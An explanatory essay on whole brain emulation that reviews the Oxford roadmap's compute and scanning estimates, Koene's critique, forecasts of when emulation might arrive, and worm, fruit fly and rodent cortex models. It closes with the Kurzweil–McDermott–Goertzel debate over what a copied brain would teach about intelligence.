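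In principle, a builder could avoid learning any biology by working at level 10, but no foreseeable computer could run the result. Computers might be able to run the middle levels, but there the builder would have to work out the complex behaviour of cell membranes.

In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two hoped for a coarser level. Two others thought parts of a first emulation might need level 8 or 9, although most of it could move to the coarser level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. Fiala thought a model needed at least level 4 to capture an individual, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and chemical messengers contribute to the brain's computation.

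The level 5 figure of 10^22 operations per second comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments, each needing about 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps per second. (The same calculation for level 4, with 10^15 connections, 10 operations per step and 1,000 steps per second, gives 10^19 rather than the table's 10^18, but Sandberg and Bostrom offered only rough orders of magnitude.) An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 1,000 chips could supply the computing for level 4 at the table's figure. Level 5 would take ten million chips and level 6 ten billion. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental price used in the LessWrong estimate of an emulation's cost, an hour of thought would cost $2,000 at level 4 and $20 million at level 5.

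Understanding the brain better could reduce the computation an emulation needs. By these figures, showing that level 4 is enough would cut it by a factor of ten million compared with level 6. Understanding had already reduced the computation needed to model single neurons. The standard model of how a neuron fires, which Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond. In 2003 Eugene Izhikevich analysed the mathematics of that model and found a pair of simpler equations that reproduce at least as many firing patterns with 13 operations. The simpler equations do not describe the physics of the cell, and whether an emulation could use them depends on whether the omitted physics affects the rest of the network.

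Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power. For level 4, they gave 2019 if costs followed the trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. The corresponding dates were 2033 and 2068 for level 5, and 2044 and 2087 for level 6. They expected the memory requirement to be easier to meet. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found instead that memory and the speed of the links between chips limited simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing power did.

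### The size of the scan

The participants agreed that reaching levels 4 to 6 would require a microscope that could resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The thinnest axons and the necks of the small spines that carry many synapses can be only about 50 nanometres wide, so tracing them requires finer resolution than that in at least two directions. Slice thickness limits the resolution in the third direction.

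Each block, or voxel, measures 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, which gives it a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres, or 1.25 × 10^-24 cubic metres. A brain of 1.4 litres, or 1.4 × 10^-3 cubic metres, therefore contains about 1.1 × 10^21 voxels. Sandberg and Bostrom use this number in one place and 1.4 × 10^21 in another, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

An electron microscope of the time could image about a million voxels per second, so it would have needed about 35 million years to image a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined using 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each. If only a tenth of the brain needed the full resolution, these could finish in under four years, after 1,000 cutting machines had sliced the brain for three and a half years. They thought a 1,000-beam microscope could exist within ten years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 the best microscopes had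 91 beams and averaged 100 to 200 million voxels per second in continuous use, at most a fifth of the speed Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped for. Neuroscientists also tended to use somewhat larger voxels, 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. A human brain has about 1.5 × 10^20 voxels at 20 nanometres, so one of these microscopes would need at least 24,000 years to image it.

Even perfect electron microscope images would leave out some information. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, but they look just like active ones in the images. Someone who had only the images would model them as active connections. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a scan would probably have to detect the receptor as well, perhaps by staining each slice with antibodies before imaging it.

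### Where understanding comes in

The silent synapse illustrates a general point that Sandberg and Bostrom concede. They say that an emulation requires little functional understanding, but add that it "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". They expect builders to need a broad grasp of many low-level processes, though far less than a full understanding of the mind.

One reason an emulation requires some understanding of the brain is that somebody has to decide what to record. Sandberg and Bostrom listed possible complications and guessed how likely each was to matter. They thought it very likely that an emulation would need neurotransmitters and ion channels that nobody had yet discovered. They thought it somewhat likely that it would need chemical signals that spread through the tissue between cells, like those Byrnes later described among oxytocin neurons, and very unlikely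 that it would need quantum computation. Only people with theories about what each thing does could make such a list. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still called it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and thought that only a cycle of modelling and experiment could settle it.

Builders also need some understanding of the brain to test an emulation. Partly for this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted people to start with the retina, which is easy to reach and fairly well understood, rather than a column of cortex. Many neuroscientists study cortical columns, but their inputs, outputs and function are poorly understood, so it would be hard to tell whether a copy worked.

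Some tests don't require a theory of how brains work. A researcher could train a snail or an insect, scan it and check whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. Researchers can also grow artificial neurons with a program called NETMORPH, make virtual slices of them and check whether their software recovers the original network. But the animal test can show only that something is wrong, not what, and the NETMORPH test covers the tracing of connections but not the model of what neurons do.

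Understanding the brain would also weaken the case for copying it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that people with a high-level understanding of the mind could probably build an AI directly, which would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation. Emulation is most attractive if people learn a great deal about cells before they learn much about minds.

### Koene's objection

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, took part in the workshop but later criticized the roadmap. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that those involved largely agreed it was not a roadmap, because it gave no concrete plan for achieving emulation. His main complaint was that it dealt almost entirely with how to record the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification.

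System identification means working out what an unknown component does from the signals that go in and come out. Koene's model was the work of Ted Berger, who was developing a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Berger's group recorded the spikes entering and leaving a piece of tissue and fitted a mathematical function to them, called a Volterra expansion. In its simplest form, the output at time t is a constant, plus a weighted sum of past inputs, plus a weighted sum of products of pairs of past inputs, and so on:

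y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) x(t−a) + Σ k₂(a, b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

The experimenter has to find the weights k₁, k₂ and so on. With one input and a one-second memory in millisecond steps, there are 1,000 weights for single input values and about 500,000 for pairs. The number of weights grows quickly with more inputs or a longer memory, so Koene wanted researchers to divide the brain into many small boxes. They would identify each box separately, map the connections between boxes and check that the assembled pieces behave like the whole.

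Koene's criticism is too harsh in one respect. Sandberg and Bostrom devoted part of a chapter to estimating the properties of neurons and synapses from images, and called this the hardest and least understood issue in interpreting a scan. One of their milestones is to show that researchers can deduce every relevant function from scan data. But they hoped to get this information from dead tissue, whereas Koene expected researchers would also need extensive recordings from living brains.

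Later evidence mostly supports Koene on the difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. They say that watching a brain's ordinary activity often isn't enough to set a model's parameters either, and that experimenters need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes. Sandberg and Bostrom had already cited a study in which very different combinations of ion channels produced the same activity in a model neuron. But Koene's remedy may not be possible on a human scale. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map whole mammalian brains eventually, but see no prospect of recording every neuron in one in the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying the results to larger brains. Researchers would then read function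 from scans, as the roadmap planned, but only after doing much of the work that Koene asked for.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether structure is enough. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey that 312 of them answered at least in part. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. Respondents did not agree on which details someone would have to read to recover a memory, but a majority thought that these included the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. That is a finer scale than the workshop's levels 4 to 6. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could, in theory, make a working emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. Fewer than one in eight of those invited took part, so the sample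 may not be typical.

Koene's view of how much understanding must come first was closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's than his criticism suggests. He agreed that nobody needs to understand the whole brain and, like Hanson, thought that builders must know which signals matter. He guessed that the timing and pattern of spikes would often be enough, with finer measurements needed in some places. He expected researchers to study each kind of protein thoroughly in representative samples, rather than map every protein in a brain.

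Koene also asked whether a good model of something might already count as understanding it, as biologists increasingly assume. By that standard, anyone who finishes an emulation understands every part of the brain. But half a million fitted weights are no easier to grasp than the weights of a trained network. A builder could use them to predict what a piece of hippocampus does with a given input, which is detail knowledge, but not to explain why the brain needs a piece that does that.

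Koene's method also complicates the formal definition. A fitted function matches a box's outputs without copying what happens inside, so each box is only a simulation. The assembled brain can still be an emulation at the level of the boxes, as long as everything relevant that happens inside a box shows up in its signals. This condition is again scale separation, and the builder has to know where to draw the boxes.

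### Sandberg's forecast

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when four requirements for emulation might all be met: enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a way to scan a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running program. He ran the model 100,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. For instance, the level of detail varied around level 5, the budget lay between a million and a billion dollars, and serious work on scanning began within the next 30 years. In each run, emulation arrived when the last requirement was met.

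The median date was 2064, with a quarter of the successful runs before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Neuroscience was the last requirement to arrive in 35% of cases, computing power in 56% and scanning in 8%. The order matters because if neuroscience comes last, computers will already be powerful enough to run many copies, or very fast ones, as soon as the first emulation works. The first emulation might also come with little warning, since the field could seem to make no progress for decades.

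Sandberg's forecast gives a 50% chance of emulation by 2064 only if emulation arrives at all, a condition Mandelbaum leaves out when citing it. In a fifth of the runs computers never became good enough, which lowers the chance by 2064 to about 40%. Sandberg described the inputs as his own guesses. The forecast also assumes that neuroscientists can learn to interpret a scan. He thought there was probably no way to estimate how long that would take, because nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until they know what kind of problem it is.

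The date also depends on assumptions about computing costs. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that an earlier version, with a median of 2059, assumed these costs would soon reach a floor. When Sandberg tried a simple exponential curve with no floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because the curve followed the slower long-term trend and missed the faster progress since 2000.

The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed gave a median date of around 2125 for a human emulation, later than Sandberg's main forecast. They expected a mouse emulation around 2065, and did not expect even the worm *C. elegans* to be emulated until about 2045.

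## Worm, fly and rat cortex: the copying route in practice

The worm *C. elegans* is the oldest practical test of the copying route. Its wiring diagram was almost forty years old when some neuroscientists guessed that nobody would emulate the worm until about 2045. Of the other tests, researchers have studied the fruit fly and small pieces of rodent cortex most closely.

### A map without a working worm

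*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between them. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens, because their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough. The map combined parts of five animals, including a larva and a male. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly from one cell to another. Worms all have nearly the same layout of neurons, but later maps showed that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

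In Hanson's scheme, such a map supplies the list of units and connections but not the rules the units follow. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung points out that the 1986 map did not show which synapses excite the next cell and which inhibit it. He adds that most worm neurons don't fire spikes, so the usual simple model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, does not fit them. Electrical recordings could lead to a better model, but they are harder to make in the worm than in a mouse.

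Seung also noticed that the worm's neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every left-right pair of neurons may need its own model. Byrnes worried that a brain might have too many different components for copying to save any work. In the worm, the number of types is not much smaller than the number of neurons, whereas a human brain has vastly more neurons than types. This difference is a reasonable reply to people who take the worm's failure as proof that larger brains are hopeless. A human brain would still not be easy to emulate, since someone has to model every type.

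OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm, from ion channels up to a body moving through fluid. Experimenters had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers filled the gaps with data on related channels in other species. In the version its developers described in 2018, the neurons drove the muscles but received no feedback from the body. The simulated worm could move, but it couldn't follow a chemical trail, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn.

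In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model in which the worm's brain, body and surroundings affect one another. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, each split into tiny compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and set the parameters of the rest according to their functional group, such as sensory or motor. They then adjusted the synapses by computer until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in living worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does, and it moves forward poorly if the synapses or gap junctions are deleted. But the team did not strictly require the synapses to fit what biologists know about each neuron's transmitter, so a good match with recorded activity is weak evidence that the simulated synapses resemble the real ones.

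A year earlier, Randi and colleagues had shown that signals in the worm often take routes its wiring diagram does not predict. They used worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, switched on one neuron at a time, and measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Many of the fast responses seemed to depend on neuropeptides, molecules that a neuron releases into the surrounding tissue and that can act on cells it has no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes any of them.

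Sandberg and Bostrom thought it only somewhat likely that an emulation would need signals of this kind. Seung wrote that he might have to abandon his slogan "You are your connectome" if these signals turned out to be critical, and for the worm, at least, the slogan looks wrong.

Recordings from living worms could fill in some of the missing rules, but they are incomplete too. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the best recordings cover about half the neurons for a few minutes. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no software can track its twisting body. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' next activity without modeling the biology. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds, and extending them to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. In 2023 Haspel and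 colleagues proposed stimulating the worm's neurons systematically to work out what each one does with its inputs, which would apply Koene's system identification to a whole animal. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years of human work. That was about 19 minutes per neuron, compared with 11 hours for an earlier team.

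Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model with hardly any other data. They gave every neuron the same simple rule:

τ dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, I is its total input and τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

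w(i, j) = W × s(j) × n(i, j)

where n(i, j) is the number of synapses on the map and s(j) is +1 if neuron j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. W is the same for the whole brain. If one neuron has 20 excitatory synapses onto a cell and another has 5 inhibitory ones, a spike from each gives the cell a net push of 15W.

The team had to fit only one number, W. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They took τ and the other constants from earlier studies, and the signs from software that predicts a neuron's transmitter from microscope images.

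To test the model, they stimulated taste neurons, or the neurons that sense movement of the antennae, and noted which other neurons became active. They also silenced neurons in the model to see which ones feeding and grooming depended on. Then they compared the results with recordings from real flies, and with flies in which they had silenced or activated the same neurons. The model was right in 91% of 164 comparisons. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the 2025 report that gives this figure.)

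The builders needed much less functional understanding than Byrnes's examples would suggest. They needed to know which neurons detect sugar and which one moves the mouthparts, which decades of fly research had established, but not how the feeding circuit reaches its decision. The model also provided some functional understanding. It predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments supported the prediction. In a companion study, researchers used the model to work out how different circuits make a walking fly stop.

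These crude neurons did better than the detailed ones in the worm models partly because wiring seems to determine a great deal in flies. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, gives the example of a physical ring of neurons that serves as the fly's compass, with activity moving round the ring as the fly turns. They also did better because Shiu's team required less of the model. As Schons notes, most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the feeding test. The model's neurons do nothing until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also has no hunger and cannot learn. It has a counterpart for nearly every neuron, as an emulation should, but lacks the ordinary background activity that the 2008 roadmap requires of even a basic emulation.

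Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the work depended on more than a decade of research into the structure of the fly's brain. The visual system consists of hundreds of columns with nearly the same wiring, so the team could extend a map of a small region to about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. They still needed a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a synapse strength for each pair of connected types, and they found these values by training the model.

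The researchers assumed that the circuit's job is to detect motion. They converted frames from an animated film, *Sintel*, into patterns of light on a fly's eye and fed these to the model. A second, smaller network estimated from the neurons' activity how fast and in which direction each point in the scene was moving. Training adjusted the unknown numbers to improve these estimates. Afterwards, many of the model's cells behaved like their counterparts in real flies. For example, the T4 and T5 cells responded to movement in particular directions, although the training used no recordings from them. With the wrong signs or the wrong wiring, the model did much worse.

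This result supports Byrnes more than Hanson, because the team replaced many measurements with one fact about the circuit's function. In Marr's terms, they knew the computation and much of the hardware, and training supplied the rest. The method works only where someone can say what a circuit is for. Motion detection takes a few words to describe, and a programmer can check the answer against the film. Nobody can write a comparable training goal for most of the human cortex.

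Pospisil and colleagues would rather measure how strongly each neuron affects the others. A fly's brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse, which leaves around two million. This shortcut works only if neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, and Randi's results in worms give some reason to doubt that.

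### Flies with bodies

A brain model that eats and walks in a virtual world looks far more convincing than a list of correct predictions about neurons. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated fly body that walks, flies and makes sharp turns. A trained network controls it, and Janelia, the research campus where they built it, quotes Vaxenburg calling this network "a little brain". But the network learned by imitating the movements of real flies and is not based on a fly's wiring, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation, like the language model trained on a diary.

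In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the company had joined existing models, including Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual system model and a published fly body.

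The program passes information from the body to the brain and back every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Virtual dust or sugar activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs, and the program reads a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, including two that control turning and one that controls forward speed. Separate controllers, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. Eon Systems compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

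The company was frank about the limits. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these outgoing neurons, while the model uses only a few. What the fly sees has little effect on what it does, so the company called the visual activity somewhat "decorative". It also admitted choosing by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. (The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports instead that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, to join the parts.)

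These details did not satisfy critics, some of whom were close to the company. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, had told the company that it needed very good evidence before saying it had uploaded a fly. Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post on LessWrong, asked whether activity in the model's compass ring tracked the fly's heading, and how the brain could control the legs without a nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argued that nobody can judge the model from its behaviour alone and that someone must check whether its internal activity follows known biological patterns.

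Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, demonstrated the problem by putting a worm's brain into a fly's body. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons and randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. Then they trained a network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The creature walked very much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking. All the learning took place in the trained network. Brunton and colleagues thought a randomly wired network would have worked just as well in place of the worm's brain.

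*The digital sphinx* shows that Eon's video is poor evidence of a faithful brain, because trained controllers produced the walking in both simulated flies. One reviewer took the paper as a rebuttal of Eon, but Eon's program reads neurons that experiments have linked to turning, grooming and feeding, whereas the sphinx's neurons have no such links. The paper also doesn't undermine Shiu's results, which came from comparing particular neurons with those of real flies. Any fidelity Eon's fly has as a copy was already present in Shiu's model before it was given a body.

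On 3 September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with Janelia. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days people had connected it to video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most did not run all the way from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it had overlearned one song and could not play others. In other cases a trained network produced the behavior, much as in the sphinx.

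Including the nerve cord may let future models follow a command from the brain to the neurons that move the legs, without a controller chosen by hand. Modellers would then have to match thousands of sensory and motor neurons to the right sensors and muscles, a task that Brunton and colleagues say is only partly done.

### Rat and mouse cortex

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, using an IBM supercomputer, and in 2009 promised a simulated human brain within ten years. The same year a rival team at IBM announced a "cat-scale" simulation with much simpler neurons. Markram called it a scam in a letter to the company and sent copies to reporters. The New Atlantis pointed out that such labels mean little, because programmers could simplify the neurons further, use the spare computing power to add more of them and call the result "human-scale".

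Seung thought that Markram's letter cast doubt on Blue Brain as well. Anyone can run a huge number of equations and say that they resemble a brain, and he thought Blue Brain had a potentially fatal flaw, "the lack of a well-defined criterion for judging success". People might one day recognise a finished emulation by talking to it, but that would not help them judge whether an early model was on the right track. He also objected that Blue Brain, with no map of the cortex's wiring to work from, assumed that neurons connect at random wherever their branches touch. Researchers had already found exceptions.

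In 2015 Markram and colleagues published Blue Brain's best-known result, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses representing a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. By 2024 the project had a model with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team placed 60 types of cell at the densities found in real tissue and adjusted their ion channels until they fired as real cells do in the laboratory. They put synapses wherever branches came close together, then removed enough to match measured densities.

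They also had tests by then, which partly answers Seung. They compared the model's spontaneous activity with that of living animals, simulated the movement of a whisker and repeated five laboratory experiments, though they used two of these to tune the model. Zanichelli and colleagues did not find the tests conclusive. Most of the whisker data came from a different part of the cortex than the one modelled. More importantly, many combinations of settings can produce similar activity, so a match does not show that the mechanism is right.

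Building the model required an enormous amount of detailed knowledge but almost no theory of what this piece of cortex does for the rat. The work did produce some insights, such as the finding in the 2015 version that a small change in calcium could tip the tissue from synchronised bursts into irregular firing. But this describes how the tissue behaves and does not explain what it computes. Sandberg and Bostrom had advised against starting with a column of cortex for this reason.

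In 2013 Markram's plans became the basis of the Human Brain Project, which the European Union expected to cost about a billion euros. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter protesting its narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of it in 2015, and the project turned towards shared databases and computing tools for brain research. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. Blue Brain continued separately with Swiss funding until the end of 2024.

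A model from the Allen Institute in Seattle came closer to what Seung had wanted. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues simulated a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. They presented moving stripes to the model and compared its neurons' firing rates and preferred directions with recordings from mice. By changing the wiring and checking which versions still matched, they made predictions about how the real cortex is wired, some of which other experiments confirmed. Clear comparisons also helped another team learn from the model's failures. In 2023 they found a kind of electrical signal that it got wrong, and corrected it by adjusting the connections and adding feedback from elsewhere in the brain.

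Cortical modellers now have some measured wiring to use. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal before slicing its brain, so they could compare what many cells do with how they connect. Software found the synapses, but by January 2025 people had corrected the output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons.

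The same year, Wang and colleagues predicted the activity of mouse visual cortex without using a wiring diagram. They trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mice watching films. The network, which also took account of where each mouse was looking and how fast it was running, could then predict how the neurons would respond to new films. Someone who only wants such predictions may not need a copy of the brain. But the network has no synapses that correspond to the mouse's, so researchers can't use it to find out what happens when a synapse fails.

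### How far away a human emulation is

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to compute. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. The model gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Fifteen years earlier, The New Atlantis had mocked the use of "human-scale" for models like this.

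Computing power is a smaller problem than data. The table gives the position in 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | whole animal | about 150 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | brain imaged, corrections unfinished | about 80,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | whole brain | tens of thousands |
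| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2%, few neurons corrected | about 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007%, few neurons corrected | hundreds |

Wiring maps can keep growing because dead tissue can be imaged for years. Recording neural activity is harder because living brain tissue scatters light, which blurs anything deeper than about a millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn from small animals how structure relates to function. One team has recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva and then scanned the same fish's brain. Schons expected the wiring map to be ready in 2026.

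Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, is more willing than most to give prices and dates. He thinks researchers could accurately emulate a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years with about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation to cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s and a human one to cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. He acknowledges that either could easily cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

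He is optimistic mainly because brain maps are getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human corrections alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released software that Schons says cuts this work about eightyfold. Other researchers are improving methods that swell the tissue or give each neuron its own colour. Schons now thinks the mouse map could take five years and cost $100 million, although the McGovern Institute at MIT reports estimates of 10 to 15 years.

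The step from mouse to human is less certain. Extrapolating from current costs, Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the entire emulation. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would mean spending about one cent per neuron, but correcting a single rodent neuron in a map now costs about $1,000. Schons also doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because the slowest steps involve handling tissue and are limited by the speed of chemical reactions.

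Schons's dates are earlier than Sandberg's median of 2064, but the two forecasts are for slightly different things. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic, without any particular person's memories. It could reach the roadmap's fourth level, where a model behaves and learns as people generally do. Copying an individual, as Hanson proposed, would come later, and Schons gives no price or date for it.

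## What a copied brain would teach: Kurzweil, McDermott, Goertzel and a microchip

If Schons is right, researchers will one day have a working human mind on a computer, but it isn't obvious how much that would teach them about intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, Drew McDermott and Ben Goertzel disagreed about this between 2005 and 2007.

### Kurzweil's forecast

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a human judge talking to it could not tell it from a person. Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, expected brain scanning and faster computers to make this possible. During the 2020s, tiny robots called nanobots would travel through the brain's blood vessels and record its neurons at work. Researchers would use the recordings to work out how each of several hundred brain regions processes information,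 and programmers would write software that does the same job. He estimated that this software would need 10^16 calculations per second, and that a copy of a particular person would need 10^19 because it would have to include details of every neuron. The second figure falls between levels 4 and 5 of the Oxford roadmap.

Kurzweil thought that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He accepted that a brain could in theory be copied without being understood, as Hanson hoped, but thought this unlikely in practice, because people have to know how the brain works to tell which details matter. Someone copying a synapse must decide, for instance, whether to record the overall level of a neurotransmitter, the position of each molecule or its shape. Kurzweil thought people could confirm such choices only by building a machine that worked. He therefore expected general AI first and uploading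 about ten years later, at the end of the 2030s.

Unlike Hanson, Kurzweil also thought brain regions were simpler to model than neurons, much as a circuit can be simpler to describe than its transistors. The equations for a single transistor are complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers. He added that the compressed human genome is only 30 to 100 million bytes, and that little more than half of this describes the brain. A grown brain contains about a billion times as much information, but Kurzweil thought people could work out its principles without recording all of it, because each region repeats the same patterns.

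Kurzweil also took the brain as evidence that human-level AI is possible. He saw no barrier in principle to learning how a brain works and reproducing that in a computer. Goertzel (2007), in *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, thought it obvious that mapping what the brain does and emulating it in a machine would produce an AI. If the brain turned out to depend on large-scale quantum effects, engineers would just need a quantum computer.

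The scanning part of the forecast has failed. Kurzweil reported that the resolution by volume of noninvasive brain scanners was doubling every year. The most common method, fMRI, could then resolve blocks of brain one to three millimetres wide. Twenty-one more doublings would have shrunk that width to roughly 8 to 23 thousandths of a millimetre by 2026, about the size of a neuron's cell body. But fMRI still can't show individual cells, and nobody has built the nanobots.

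Kurzweil's predicted date has held up better than the reasoning behind it. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked how long a functioning artificial brain would take, Kurzweil replied that he had always said 2029. Language models already pass short versions of the Turing test, but their makers trained them on text rather than deriving them from brain scans. Kurzweil had allowed for this in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he wrote that reverse engineering the brain was not the only route. His other famous date, 2045 for a "singularity" of very rapid change, depends less on neuroscience. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he based it largely on hardware trends and a guess about how much computing would transform society.

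### McDermott's objections and Goertzel's reply

McDermott (2006), in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, objected that better scans help only if researchers also get better at understanding what neurons compute. Kurzweil thought they would, since working models of brain regions were appearing only slightly later than the data they required. His main example was Lloyd Watts's software, which located and identified sounds using five parallel pathways modelled on human hearing. The worm *C. elegans* is a harder test, and there understanding has not kept up with the data. Nobody can emulate the animal forty years after its wiring was first mapped.

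McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, also argued that even a perfect duplicate of a brain would not confirm AI. This seems right if AI is a theory about how thinking works, since parents produce new human brains without confirming any theory of intelligence. Unlike a baby, a duplicate on a computer would prove that some program can think, which is enough for Kurzweil's claim that AI is possible. But it would not show whether AI researchers' ideas about thinking were correct.

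Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI himself, answered in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) that people would learn a great deal from an uploaded brain because they could observe and alter it at will. In his plan, researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to copy it, and engineers would run the copy on a computer. Researchers would then experiment on the copy until they had a science of intelligence, which he expected to take years or decades. Finally, they would use that science to design minds from its principles instead of copying them.

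The third step would be much easier on a copy than on a living brain. An experimenter could save the copy's state, ask it a riddle and record every neuron while the copy answered. The experimenter could then restore the saved state, switch off one type of cell and ask the same riddle. A living person would remember the riddle, and no instrument can record every neuron in a human head.

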